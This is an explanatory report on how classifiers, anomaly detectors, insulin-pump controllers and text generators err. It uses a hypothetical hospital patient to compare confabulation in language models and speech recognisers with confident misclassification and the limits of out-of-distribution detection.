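# Confabulation and Abstention in Text Generators, Classifiers, Anomaly Detectors and Control Policies

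## What the four kinds of system put out

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one small piece at a time. They sometimes state invented facts in the same form as true ones, a fault often called hallucination and sometimes called confabulation, and they often give an answer when they should say "I don't know". People usually discuss both as problems of text, but many machine-learning systems, meaning programs that engineers fit to data instead of writing the rules by hand, produce no text. A classifier assigns each input a label from a fixed list. An anomaly detector monitors a stream of data and signals when something looks abnormal. A control policy picks an action at every moment, as the software that drives a car does. These systems make mistakes too, and it is not obvious whether the mistakes are of the same sort.

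An imaginary hospital runs one system of each kind. Researchers have tested similar systems of all four kinds on real patients or their records. A 67-year-old woman with diabetes comes in with a cough and a fever. A classifier labels her chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "normal". An anomaly detector at her bedside monitors her pulse, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A control policy sets the rate of her insulin pump. When she goes home, a text generator writes her discharge summary, a letter to her family doctor about what happened in hospital and what should happen next.

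### The X-ray classifier

The X-ray enters the classifier as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings engineers have adjusted on thousands of labelled images, turns the grid into one raw score per label. Suppose the woman's X-ray gets 2.0 for pneumonia and 0.5 for normal. Raw scores have no fixed scale, so the last step converts them into probabilities with the softmax. This formula raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

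p(pneumonia) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82

The same calculation for "normal" gives 0.18. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the raw scores, so adding 10 to both scores would leave them unchanged. The probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, so the classifier would divide 100% between "pneumonia" and "normal" even for an X-ray of a knee.

The hospital turns a score into a label by using a threshold, a cut-off above which the output is "pneumonia". At a threshold of 0.5, the woman's score of 0.82 gives the label "pneumonia". If her lungs are clear, that label is a false positive. A false negative is the opposite error, the label "normal" on a patient who has pneumonia.

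*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) reports a test of a commercial tool for adults on 958 X-rays of children. Of the 144 X-rays that showed consolidation (dense patches that suggest pneumonia), the tool found 122 and missed 22. Of the 814 without it, the tool cleared 695 and wrongly marked 119. Its sensitivity, the share of X-rays with consolidation that it found, was therefore 84.7%, and its specificity, the share of the others that it cleared, was 85.4%. Although both rates were fairly high, nearly half of the tool's marks (119 of 241) were wrong, because X-rays without consolidation far outnumbered those with it.

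Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial system whose vendor had set the threshold for suspected pneumonia at 0.185. Among outpatients, sensitivity was 53.2% and specificity 86.9%. Without changing the network, they lowered the threshold to 0.044, the point below which each further percentage point of sensitivity would add more than a percentage point of alerts. Sensitivity rose to 97.9%, specificity fell to 29.4%, and the share of all outpatient X-rays that the system marked rose from 18.2% to 69.9%. Choosing a threshold requires someone to decide how many needless alerts to accept to avoid one missed pneumonia, because no threshold can eliminate both errors while the scores of ill and healthy patients overlap.

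### The bedside monitor

The simplest monitors use fixed limits. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026), a review of ward monitoring, describes a wearable system that sends an alert when the heart rate stays outside the range of 50 to 120 beats a minute, or breathing outside 8 to 24 breaths a minute, for at least 14 minutes.

The invented hospital has a more ambitious monitor, which learns what normal looks like. *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2013) describes one fitted to about 3,500 hours of readings from 150 stable patients. The fitted function, f(x), is high for combinations of vital signs common among those patients and low for rare ones. The monitor computes a novelty score, z(x) = −log f(x), and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. With natural logarithms,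 each tenfold drop in f adds about 2.3 to the score.

On her second night the woman is breathing 22 times a minute, a little fast, and her blood oxygen has fallen to 93%. Her breathing is still inside the fixed limits above, but the combination is very rare among stable patients. Clifton and colleagues point out that it typically means the lungs are failing and the body is trying to compensate. Her score crosses the threshold and a nurse comes.

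A high score means that a reading is rare, not that the patient is ill. A loose sensor can produce rare readings and cause a false alarm, which is a false positive. A patient can also get worse while her readings stay common enough not to trigger an alarm. Two reviewers later checked 94 vital-sign alerts from the fixed-limit system that Dong and Yang describe. They judged 33 true and 41 false but could not decide on the other 20, so it can be hard to tell whether an alarm was false even after the event.

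### The insulin pump

An insulin pump's control policy outputs a quantity of insulin, which can be computed in several ways. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* explains the proportional-integral-derivative controller, which bases the dose on how far glucose is from its target, how much deviation has built up over time, and how fast the level is changing. Another family of controllers predicts future glucose levels and sets the dose accordingly.

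The hospital's pump resembles the one that Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, a trial with 49 surgical patients. Every five minutes, the software computes a new insulin rate from the glucose reading, its trend and the insulin still active in the body. Hard limits override this calculation, so the background rate cannot exceed three times its preset value, and delivery stops when glucose falls below 4.4 mmol/L. Nurses still gave the doses for meals by hand. Patients on this system spent 76.4% of the time in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, compared with 61.2% for patients with a conventional pump.

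Suppose the woman's glucose is 11 and rising, and her preset rate is 0.8 units an hour. The calculation gives a rate of 2.9, and the cap reduces it to 2.4. The pump then delivers insulin at that rate until the next reading, without a person checking the number first.

A dose can be too high or too low, and by varying amounts, so "false positive" and "false negative" describe dosing errors poorly. Small errors can matter. *A Wearable, Dual Closed‐loop Insulin Delivery System for Precision Diabetes Management* reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately changed the dose that the algorithm recommended. Glucose went too high when they gave 80% of that dose and too low when they gave 120%. The dose also changes the patient's condition, which affects the next reading. The X-ray classifier has no such feedback loop, because a wrong label doesn't change the image.

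### The discharge summary

The text generator starts from the woman's record. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a version tested at a Dutch university hospital. Software gathered the clinical notes and problem list in date order, added instructions, and passed everything to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Such a model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score for every token based on the text so far, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the summary so far ends with "She received a course of". "Amoxicillin" might get a probability of 0.7 and "doxycycline" 0.1, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The program selects one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it selects a token that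 marks the end. Mehri and colleagues set the program to always select the most likely token; other settings draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program's summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians'.

The 0.7 is a probability that this token comes next. It is no direct measure of whether the woman took amoxicillin.

A discharge summary can go wrong by leaving out something the next doctor needs or by including something false. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (Ganzinger and colleagues, 2025) checked 25 summaries in German and found an average of 2.84 mistakes in each. A third gave the wrong age, although the model had the dates of birth and discharge needed to work it out. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) asked doctors in London whether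 they would sign summaries by GPT-4. In the final test, they refused one of nine and wanted minor changes to five. Mehri and colleagues had better results with 292 summaries. The weak ones mostly lacked something, and the clinicians who rated them noted no invented content. But those clinicians could not see the full patient record, so they could have missed a plausible invented detail.

### Calibration, and data that change

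The X-ray classifier gave the woman a score of 0.82. A doctor can read that as an 82% chance of pneumonia only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70 of every 100 such days. Testing her calibration takes many days with the same forecast, since one dry day doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

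If the classifier is well calibrated, about 82 of every 100 X-rays with scores near 0.82 come from patients with pneumonia. This test does not apply directly to the monitor's novelty score or the pump's dose, because neither is a probability.

Calibration can also be good in one hospital and bad in another. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They used the AUC to measure how well the scores ranked patients. The AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random one without (0.5 is random guessing, 1 is perfect). A classifier trained on images from both hospital systems reached 0.931 on new images from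 the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Part of the high figure came from differences between hospitals and had little to do with patients' lungs. Another network could identify an image's hospital system from the image alone, with over 99.9% accuracy for the two training sites, and a rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Calibration degraded more than ranking. On a plot of actual against predicted rates, a slope of 1 means that the two rise by the same amount. Zech and colleagues found a slope of 0.047 when they trained on Mount Sinai data and tested on NIH data, and 10.4 when they did the reverse.

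Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data in use a shift. Most models assume that both come from the same source in the same proportions. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and they warn that confidence values can mislead when it fails. The effect on performance varies. Zech and colleagues found a clear loss in three of their five comparisons between familiar and outside hospitals. The adult X-ray tool did well on children in one respect, with an AUC of 0.94 for relevant findings of any kind.

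The other systems in the hospital also face shifts. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and the patients in the Dutch test left hospital in April 2025, so a medicine that came into use in between could appear in their notes but not in the training data. Insulin needs change within a single stay. *Postoperative insulin requirements in surgical patients receiving fully automated insulin delivery* (Krutkyte, Escorihuela‐Altaba and colleagues, 2025) reports on 36 patients whose daily need had risen 2.4-fold by the tenth day after surgery. The pumps still kept glucose in range 89% of the time, because each new reading showed whether the last dose had been too small or too large. An X-ray classifier gets no such correction unless somebody supplies the true diagnosis.

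### Two meanings of "generative"

Calling the discharge program generative and the X-ray classifier discriminative can be misleading, because both words have an older, statistical meaning that draws a different distinction.

In statistics, a generative model describes the data themselves. To diagnose pneumonia, it would learn how fever, cough and oxygen levels are distributed among patients with the disease and among patients without it, and how common the disease is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the label:

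P(label | data) = P(data | label) × P(label) / P(data)

A discriminative model learns the left-hand side directly and does not model what patients look like in general. The textbook pair is naive Bayes, which is generative, and logistic regression, which is discriminative. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) shows that, for discrete inputs, the two can draw the same boundaries between labels and differ only in what training maximises. Naive Bayes maximises the probability of data and labels together, while logistic regression maximises the probability of the labels given the data. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) cites a result by Ng and Jordan that generative classifiers approach their final error rate sooner, but discriminative ones end with a lower error rate.

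In everyday use, "generative" describes a system's output. Carenzo and colleagues define generative AI as AI that can create new content such as text. The discharge program is generative in that sense because its output is open-ended, while the classifier chooses from a fixed list.

The bedside monitor is generative only in the statistical sense. It models the vital signs of stable patients, but it can put out only an alarm or silence. Clifton and colleagues also describe discriminative detectors, which learn only the boundary around normal readings. A nurse who heard the alarm could not tell which type of detector had set it off. The discharge program is generative in both senses, since it produces text and its next-token probabilities can be multiplied together to give the probability of a whole text. Yet each of those next-token probabilities has the form P(label | data), with the next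 token as the label.

Open-ended and fixed output can come from the same internal mechanism. The X-ray classifier and the language model both use a softmax, but the classifier applies it once to two labels, while the language model applies it to its vocabulary repeatedly and adds each chosen token to the next input. The classifier therefore has two possible answers, while a 150-token text has 10^750 possible forms if the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens.

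Unless its designers give it a way to abstain, a plain classifier also returns one of its labels for every input, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues observe in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). A language model can at least write "I don't know", because the words are in its vocabulary.

Two questions remain about the woman's four systems. The first is whether an invented drug in her discharge summary is the same kind of error as a confident label of "pneumonia" for clear lungs, a false alarm in the night or an overdose from the pump. The second is whether a method that makes one system hold back when it is likely to be wrong would also work in the other three.

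## What confabulation means, and whether a fixed set of labels allows it

### From neuropsychology to AI

A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, may describe in detail a weekend trip that never happened. Neuropsychologists call this confabulation. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the patient fills a gap in memory with something plausible, typically believes it, and does not intend to deceive anyone. Questions whose right answer is "I don't know" tend to trigger confabulation in Korsakoff patients.

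The word "hallucination" came into AI from computer vision, where it originally had a positive meaning. It described programs that sharpened a blurred picture by supplying detail the camera had not recorded. A survey by Ji and colleagues, quoted in a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Hallucination vs Confabulation*, credits Baker and Kanade with the first use. Researchers later applied the word to unwanted generated text.

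The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) preferred the clinical word, "confabulation". The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024) defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts something the system wrote earlier.

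It therefore covers two kinds of error that researchers often separate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls an error intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. In the paper's example of an intrinsic error, the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A wrong birthday for a real person is an extrinsic error. A discharge summary can contain both kinds. The German summaries that gave the wrong age contradicted dates in the record, but an invented allergy might be false without contradicting anything in the record.

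Some researchers define "confabulation" more narrowly, and their definitions conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the word for almost the opposite case, a confident answer that stays wrong however they rephrase the question. If some rewording or setting produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", so they could not classify the sotorasib error as a confabulation. They take the term "semantic illusion" from a trick question about how many animals of each kind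 Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah. De Boer and colleagues use the same question to illustrate confabulation.

### The dispute over the two words

The main objection to "hallucination" is that the word means a false perception, and a language model that invents a reference has not misperceived anything. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "confabulation" better describes what happens, since the model builds a plausible account from learned patterns and nothing marks the account as wrong. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, makes a similar case to doctors, whose trust in these systems may depend on the words they hear.

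People are used to the word "hallucination", and Smith and colleagues concede that more people understand it than "confabulation". A better reason to use it is that the clinical meaning of "confabulation" is too specific, which is why Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term. Confabulation refers to errors that come from missing or inaccessible knowledge, but many of a language model's errors concern facts that the same model gives correctly when someone rephrases the question. Calling all of these errors confabulations would assume a cause that is often absent.

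In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject both words. They point out that psychologists and philosophers do not agree on what confabulation is. Even if it means the memory disorder, the comparison fails because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate to make sense of their own lives, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do this. They ask what anyone would lose by giving up all mental metaphors for these mistakes.

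These objections are sound if the word is supposed to explain the error, but they have less force if it only names a kind of output. The name still needs a definition that lets us decide which outputs it covers, and researchers have been slow to supply one. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

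### Three conditions

Confabulation can be defined without referring to minds. A system confabulates when its output includes unsupported content, that content is specific and was added by the system itself, and it has the same form as supported content.

Support for an output can come from the input, retrieved documents, or training data, depending on what the output is meant to be. Training data may make amoxicillin the most likely drug for pneumonia, but a discharge summary is meant to record what a particular patient took, and only the patient's notes can support it.

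NIST requires confabulated content to be false. This report uses lack of support as the test instead, because an unsupported statement can be true and a supported one can be false. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A fourth attempt might have produced the right date, but that answer would have been no more trustworthy than the others. A model that repeats a common misconception from its training data, by contrast, has support for a false statement. De Boer and colleagues call such a model misinformed and do not count the error as confabulation.

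This condition is hard to apply in practice because nobody can check what a large model's training data support on every point. Kim and colleagues offer a partial substitute, which is to ask the question in about ten different wordings and see whether the right answer ever appears. This measures whether the model can produce the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether anything supported the answer it gave. It also overcounts the questions the model can't answer, because an eleventh wording might succeed where ten had failed.

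The requirement that the content be specific and added by the system is the most contestable of the three, because it alone excludes classifiers. A label such as "pneumonia" is a specific claim, but the classifier's designers wrote it in advance and chose its level of detail. A language model also picks from a fixed list, its vocabulary, but a token such as "course" or "30" claims nothing until the model combines it with others. This lets a text generator vary the level of detail. Asked for a birthday, it could write "sometime in autumn" or "I don't know", so if it writes "30 September" without evidence, the system has added the excess precision.

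Kim and colleagues note that modern language models are fluent by default, so plausible wording does almost nothing to distinguish one output from another. The condition on delivery still excludes fiction, which is unsupported and specific but which the reader has asked for. NIST remarks that invented content in images, audio and video can be exactly what the user wants. The condition also excludes guesses that come with a warning. On questions that two models had answered wrongly, Kim and colleagues classed 36% of the errors as confabulations when the models' instructions asked only for answers. When they added an instruction that invited "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, and most of the difference became expressed uncertainty. The models presumably lacked the same knowledge both times, but the second instruction made this visible to the reader.

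The same content can therefore be a confabulation when a screen shows it without a flag, but not when the screen flags it as a guess. That seems right, since the harm depends on whether the reader has a reason to check.

### Labels and multiple-choice answers

Suppose the X-ray classifier labels a woman's clear lungs "pneumonia". If a harmless shadow caused the score, the label has some support and is a misreading. If the classifier gives the same label to a picture of a knee, the label has no support. Both labels look just like correct ones, but the classifier has added no detail, so neither error is a confabulation. A text generator that described the woman's lungs as having "a two-centimetre patch at the base of the left lung" would meet all three conditions.

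A language model can write free text, but on a multiple-choice question it may return only a letter. Kalai and colleagues compare language models with students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. A wrong "C" is a guess rather than a confabulation, because the examiner wrote the claim that the model chose. If the model then justifies "C" with a study that does not exist, the justification is a confabulation. NIST warns that invented reasoning or citations can make a wrong answer more convincing.

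### Sentences over silence

Speech recognisers provide the best test, since anyone can check whether a recording contains speech. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings used to study the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that they found whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said in about 1% of the transcripts, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations. The inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

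The rates are far higher on audio with no speech. Zolkepli tested the large-v3 version of Whisper on 1,810 such clips. It produced words on 61.9% of the silent clips (there were only 42), 97.0% of the music clips and 89.9% of the clips of other sounds. If any output counts, including a bare full stop, the rate was 100% in all three groups. The two counts should stay separate because confabulation requires specific content, and a full stop over silence, though an error, contains no false information about what somebody said.

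Other estimates for large-v3 vary widely with the test sounds and the rules for counting. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% on their non-speech test set, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3% from Barański and colleagues. Newer recognisers do better but still have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files in a set of noise recordings, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system.

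De Boer and colleagues would call these insertions hallucinations, because turning sound into text is closer to perceiving. But the sentences arise much as they do in a chatbot. According to Zolkepli, the part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model conditioned on the audio. When the sound carries little information, the model relies on learned patterns of wording and may write "thank you for watching" over a stretch of music. The sentence is specific and unsupported, and it looks the same as the rest of the transcript. Aparin and colleagues could separate these cases fairly well by examining Whisper's internal calculations, but someone who reads only the transcript doesn't have that information.

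The definition fits less well when the invented text is a stock phrase, as it often is. Zolkepli collected 40,891 of these phrases in 100 languages. A recogniser that falls back on a stock phrase behaves a little like a classifier with a default label, except that no designer chose the phrases, and researchers had to run the system to find out what they were.

### Added anatomy and phantom objects

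An MRI scanner can finish sooner if it takes fewer measurements, and a neural network can then reconstruct the full image. Write x for the true image, A for the measuring process and y for the measurements, so that y = Ax. With fewer measurements than points in the image, there are patterns n that the scanner cannot register at all, for which An = 0. Then

A(x + n) = Ax + An = y

and the images x and x + n fit the measurements equally well. Suppose the scanner records only the sum of two neighbouring points, and the sum is 10. The true values could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. The measurement cannot decide between even tissue and a small bright spot, so the network's choice depends on the images in its training data.

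If the network draws a blood vessel that the patient does not have, and the measurements could not show whether one was there, the vessel meets all three conditions. This patient's scan does not support it, the network supplied its shape and position, and it appears in the same shades of grey as the real anatomy. Some of what the network fills in is not confabulation, such as the ordinary smoothness of tissue, which the training data support well and which makes the method useful. The case is harder to classify when the network replaces a tumour with healthy-looking tissue. A radiologist would call that an omission, but the network has also drawn specific tissue there without evidence for it.

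An object detector, such as the one in a driver-assistance system, falls between a classifier and a text generator. It returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score and a label from a fixed set, but it determines how many boxes there are and where they go. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 250 billion possible boxes, and the list can also be empty. If the detector draws a box around a road sign and labels it "pedestrian", the error is a misclassification, because the box contains a real object and only the label is wrong. A "pedestrian" box on bare road, with nothing in it that resembles a person, is closer to confabulation, because the detector has supplied both the object and its location. Many real cases, such as those involving reflections and shadows, will fall somewhere between the two.

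### Training or output space

The multiple-choice case keeps the training fixed and shrinks only the output space, the set of outputs a system can return. This turns a possible confabulation into a guess. OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings paired with transcripts, much as engineers train a classifier on images paired with labels, yet Whisper still invents sentences. So the output space determines whether a system can confabulate.

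Confabulation depends mainly on whether a system can assemble a claim that nobody wrote for it and can make that claim more or less detailed. The number of possible answers matters less. A classifier with 1,000 labels has more possible answers than there are birthdays in a year, but someone wrote all of its labels in advance, including the ones it applies wrongly. A classifier with nested labels is a borderline case, because it can stop at "bird" or continue to a particular species of thrush.

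Training affects how often confabulation happens. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained further on data that included audio without speech. It produced words on 16.7% of the silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But it also recovered only 41.1% of phrases that people had actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained on both silence and synthetic speech containing the stock phrases. The best resulting version produced words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still produced words on 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices.

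### The case for counting every unsupported assertion

A broader view does not require specific, added content. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, describes hallucination as a failure to separate supported from unsupported output before it leaves the system. Hintsanen writes about language models, but that description does not depend on length or detail, so it would also cover a single label. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) also calls for extending the discussion to image synthesis and decision-making systems. Kalai and colleagues, who prove a link between generating text and classifying it, include true/false questions in their analysis.

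There are good reasons for this view. "This X-ray shows pneumonia" is an assertion, and a patient who takes needless antibiotics is no better off because the error came from a short list of labels. It is also hard to draw a line between classifiers and text generators. Engineers could add labels for the lung, the lobe and the severity, one at a time, until the classifier's output amounted to a written report, and it would be difficult to say which label made confabulation possible.

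The broad view can count every failure to abstain as confabulation. In one of Hintsanen's tests, three OpenAI models received 100 questions with no accompanying evidence, and any answer counted as a hallucination, even a correct one recalled from training data. Without an instruction to abstain, all three had a hallucination rate of 100%. Hintsanen fairly presents this as a test of abstention and not of accuracy, but "answered without evidence" already describes the result without calling it hallucination.

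The narrower definition also reflects a practical difference in how errors can be checked. A hospital can list a classifier's possible errors before switching it on and count each kind, as the researchers who tested the X-ray tool on children did. No one can list every possible error in a discharge summary, so whoever checks one has to look for errors that no one has thought of yet. A wrong "pneumonia" label, by contrast, is a single claim to check, even when the classifier gives a score of 0.99 to an image unlike anything in its training data.

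## Confident misclassification as the classifier's counterpart

The softmax divides a total score of 1 between "pneumonia" and "normal" even for an X-ray of a knee, because the classifier has no label for "none of these". This explains why it returns a label, but not why that label can score 0.99. The softmax could also have given each label 0.5, which would at least have warned the radiologist. One explanation for the high scores is the arithmetic inside neural networks, and another is what training rewards.

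### Near-certainty far from the training data

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that scaling up almost any input far enough brings such a network's confidence close to 100%.

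The proof goes as follows. Each unit is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, and every raw score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Now take an input x and multiply every number in it by a growing factor α, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. A straight line that leaves one of these regions never re-enters it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the input eventually stays in one for good. In that region, the gap between the raw scores of labels k and j is

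f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

where v stands for a label's weights and a for its constant. The constants stay fixed while the first term grows with α, so the leading label pulls away from the others without limit.

Suppose two labels have equal constants and the gap is 0.8. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. If the input stays in the same region, multiplying every number in it by ten raises the gap to 8 and the confidence to 1/(1 + e^−8), or about 99.97%.

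The theorem requires that no two labels have identical weights in a region, a condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the raw scores by a constant, doesn't help because a larger α cancels it out. A rule that discards low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, since these predictions have high confidence.

Image brightness has a minimum and a maximum, however, so images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, and they tested four networks to see how much of the effect remained. They scaled up images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8.1 and 28.1 for the other three. When they forced the scaled noise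 back into the valid brightness range, every network still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. Training that penalised high confidence on noise cut this share to 3.4% or less on three of the networks, but only to 50.2% on the one trained on house numbers.

The effect also depends on the network's design. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network separately for each input, keeps the raw scores within bounds. Confidence then cannot get arbitrarily close to 100%, although it may still reach 99.9%. They also propose adding the missing "none of these" label, with a raw score based on the squares of the network's internal numbers. If those numbers grow tenfold, the ordinary scores grow about tenfold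 and the new one about a hundredfold, so the new label eventually gets the highest score. The proof covers only inputs far from the training data. For closer ones, the network has to learn when to use the new label from examples of unfamiliar images.

### The cat-dog classifier and the airplane

A photograph of an airplane has brightness values as ordinary as those in a photograph of a cat, so it is not far away in this sense. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a classifier trained only on cats and dogs can still label it with high confidence. Training rewards the network for learning features that distinguish cats from dogs, but doesn't require it to learn features that distinguish airplanes from both. If the airplane has some of the features that mark a dog, the network may label it "dog" with a high score.

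They demonstrated this with small networks and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network that had learned to tell automobiles from trucks labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks, with confidence scores that overlapped entirely with those for real trucks.

Another network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features, the numbers it computes just before the raw scores, were almost the same for dogs as for cats. A detector that measured how far an image's features lay from those of the training classes reached an AUROC of 0.537. The AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia studies, is here the chance that the detector gives a random dog image a greater distance than a random image from the training classes, so 0.537 is barely better than guessing.

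Li and colleagues argue that confidence-based detectors conflate uncertainty about which label fits an input with uncertainty about whether the input comes from the familiar classes at all. A photograph that shows objects from two listed classes is familiar, but its label is uncertain. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains many such pictures. Networks gave them low confidence, and confidence-based detectors separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, pictures of striped textures belonged to no ImageNet class, but networks gave them as much confidence as familiar images.

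Confident misclassifications are common. Li and colleagues set a threshold on the top softmax probability that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, 66.5% of the unfamiliar images also passed. They found the same weakness in a text classifier that labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Between 83% and 88% of question-and-sentence pairs written for a different task passed the threshold. At least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions passed too, but that result is less worrying because the classifier's three labels fit those pairs, so its confident answers may have been right.

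A better detector might extract more from the same features. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors can't be trained this way because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will appear. On the hardest collections, the oracle still could not separate the two groups cleanly. Even with features from the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale image data, its AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

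Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this remaining error irreducible, because an oracle not limited to linear boundaries might reduce it. Real detectors did worse than even the linear oracle, partly because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar image. When the researchers kept only the most useful features, the AUROC of the distance-based detector rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped with one collection made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

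### Attempted repairs

Li and colleagues also tested the main fixes other researchers had proposed. Combining confidence with distance between features helped on textures but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere. Larger networks and more training data helped, though improvement was slow on the hardest images.

Another repair, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over the labels for a set of extra images. This improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar images but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of familiar kinds of object. A hospital needs a classifier that rejects knee X-rays but still works on chest X-rays from a new machine, so it would not want this tradeoff.

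A "none of these" label worked only for inputs that resembled the label's training examples. In one test, the familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the network learned "none of these" from cups and skyscrapers. It then applied the label reliably to bottles and cans, but not to hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Some methods measure how uncertain the network's parameters are, given limited training data. This uncertainty shrinks as the network trains on more familiar data, even though there are as many unfamiliar inputs as before. In a test with three familiar classes, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training data grew.

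The last approach is to model the familiar data directly and flag any input to which the model assigns a low probability, as the bedside monitor does with vital signs. Li and colleagues object that being improbable is different from being unfamiliar. Suppose half the familiar pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of ten breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will assign any dog about one hundredth the probability of any cat, although both are familiar.

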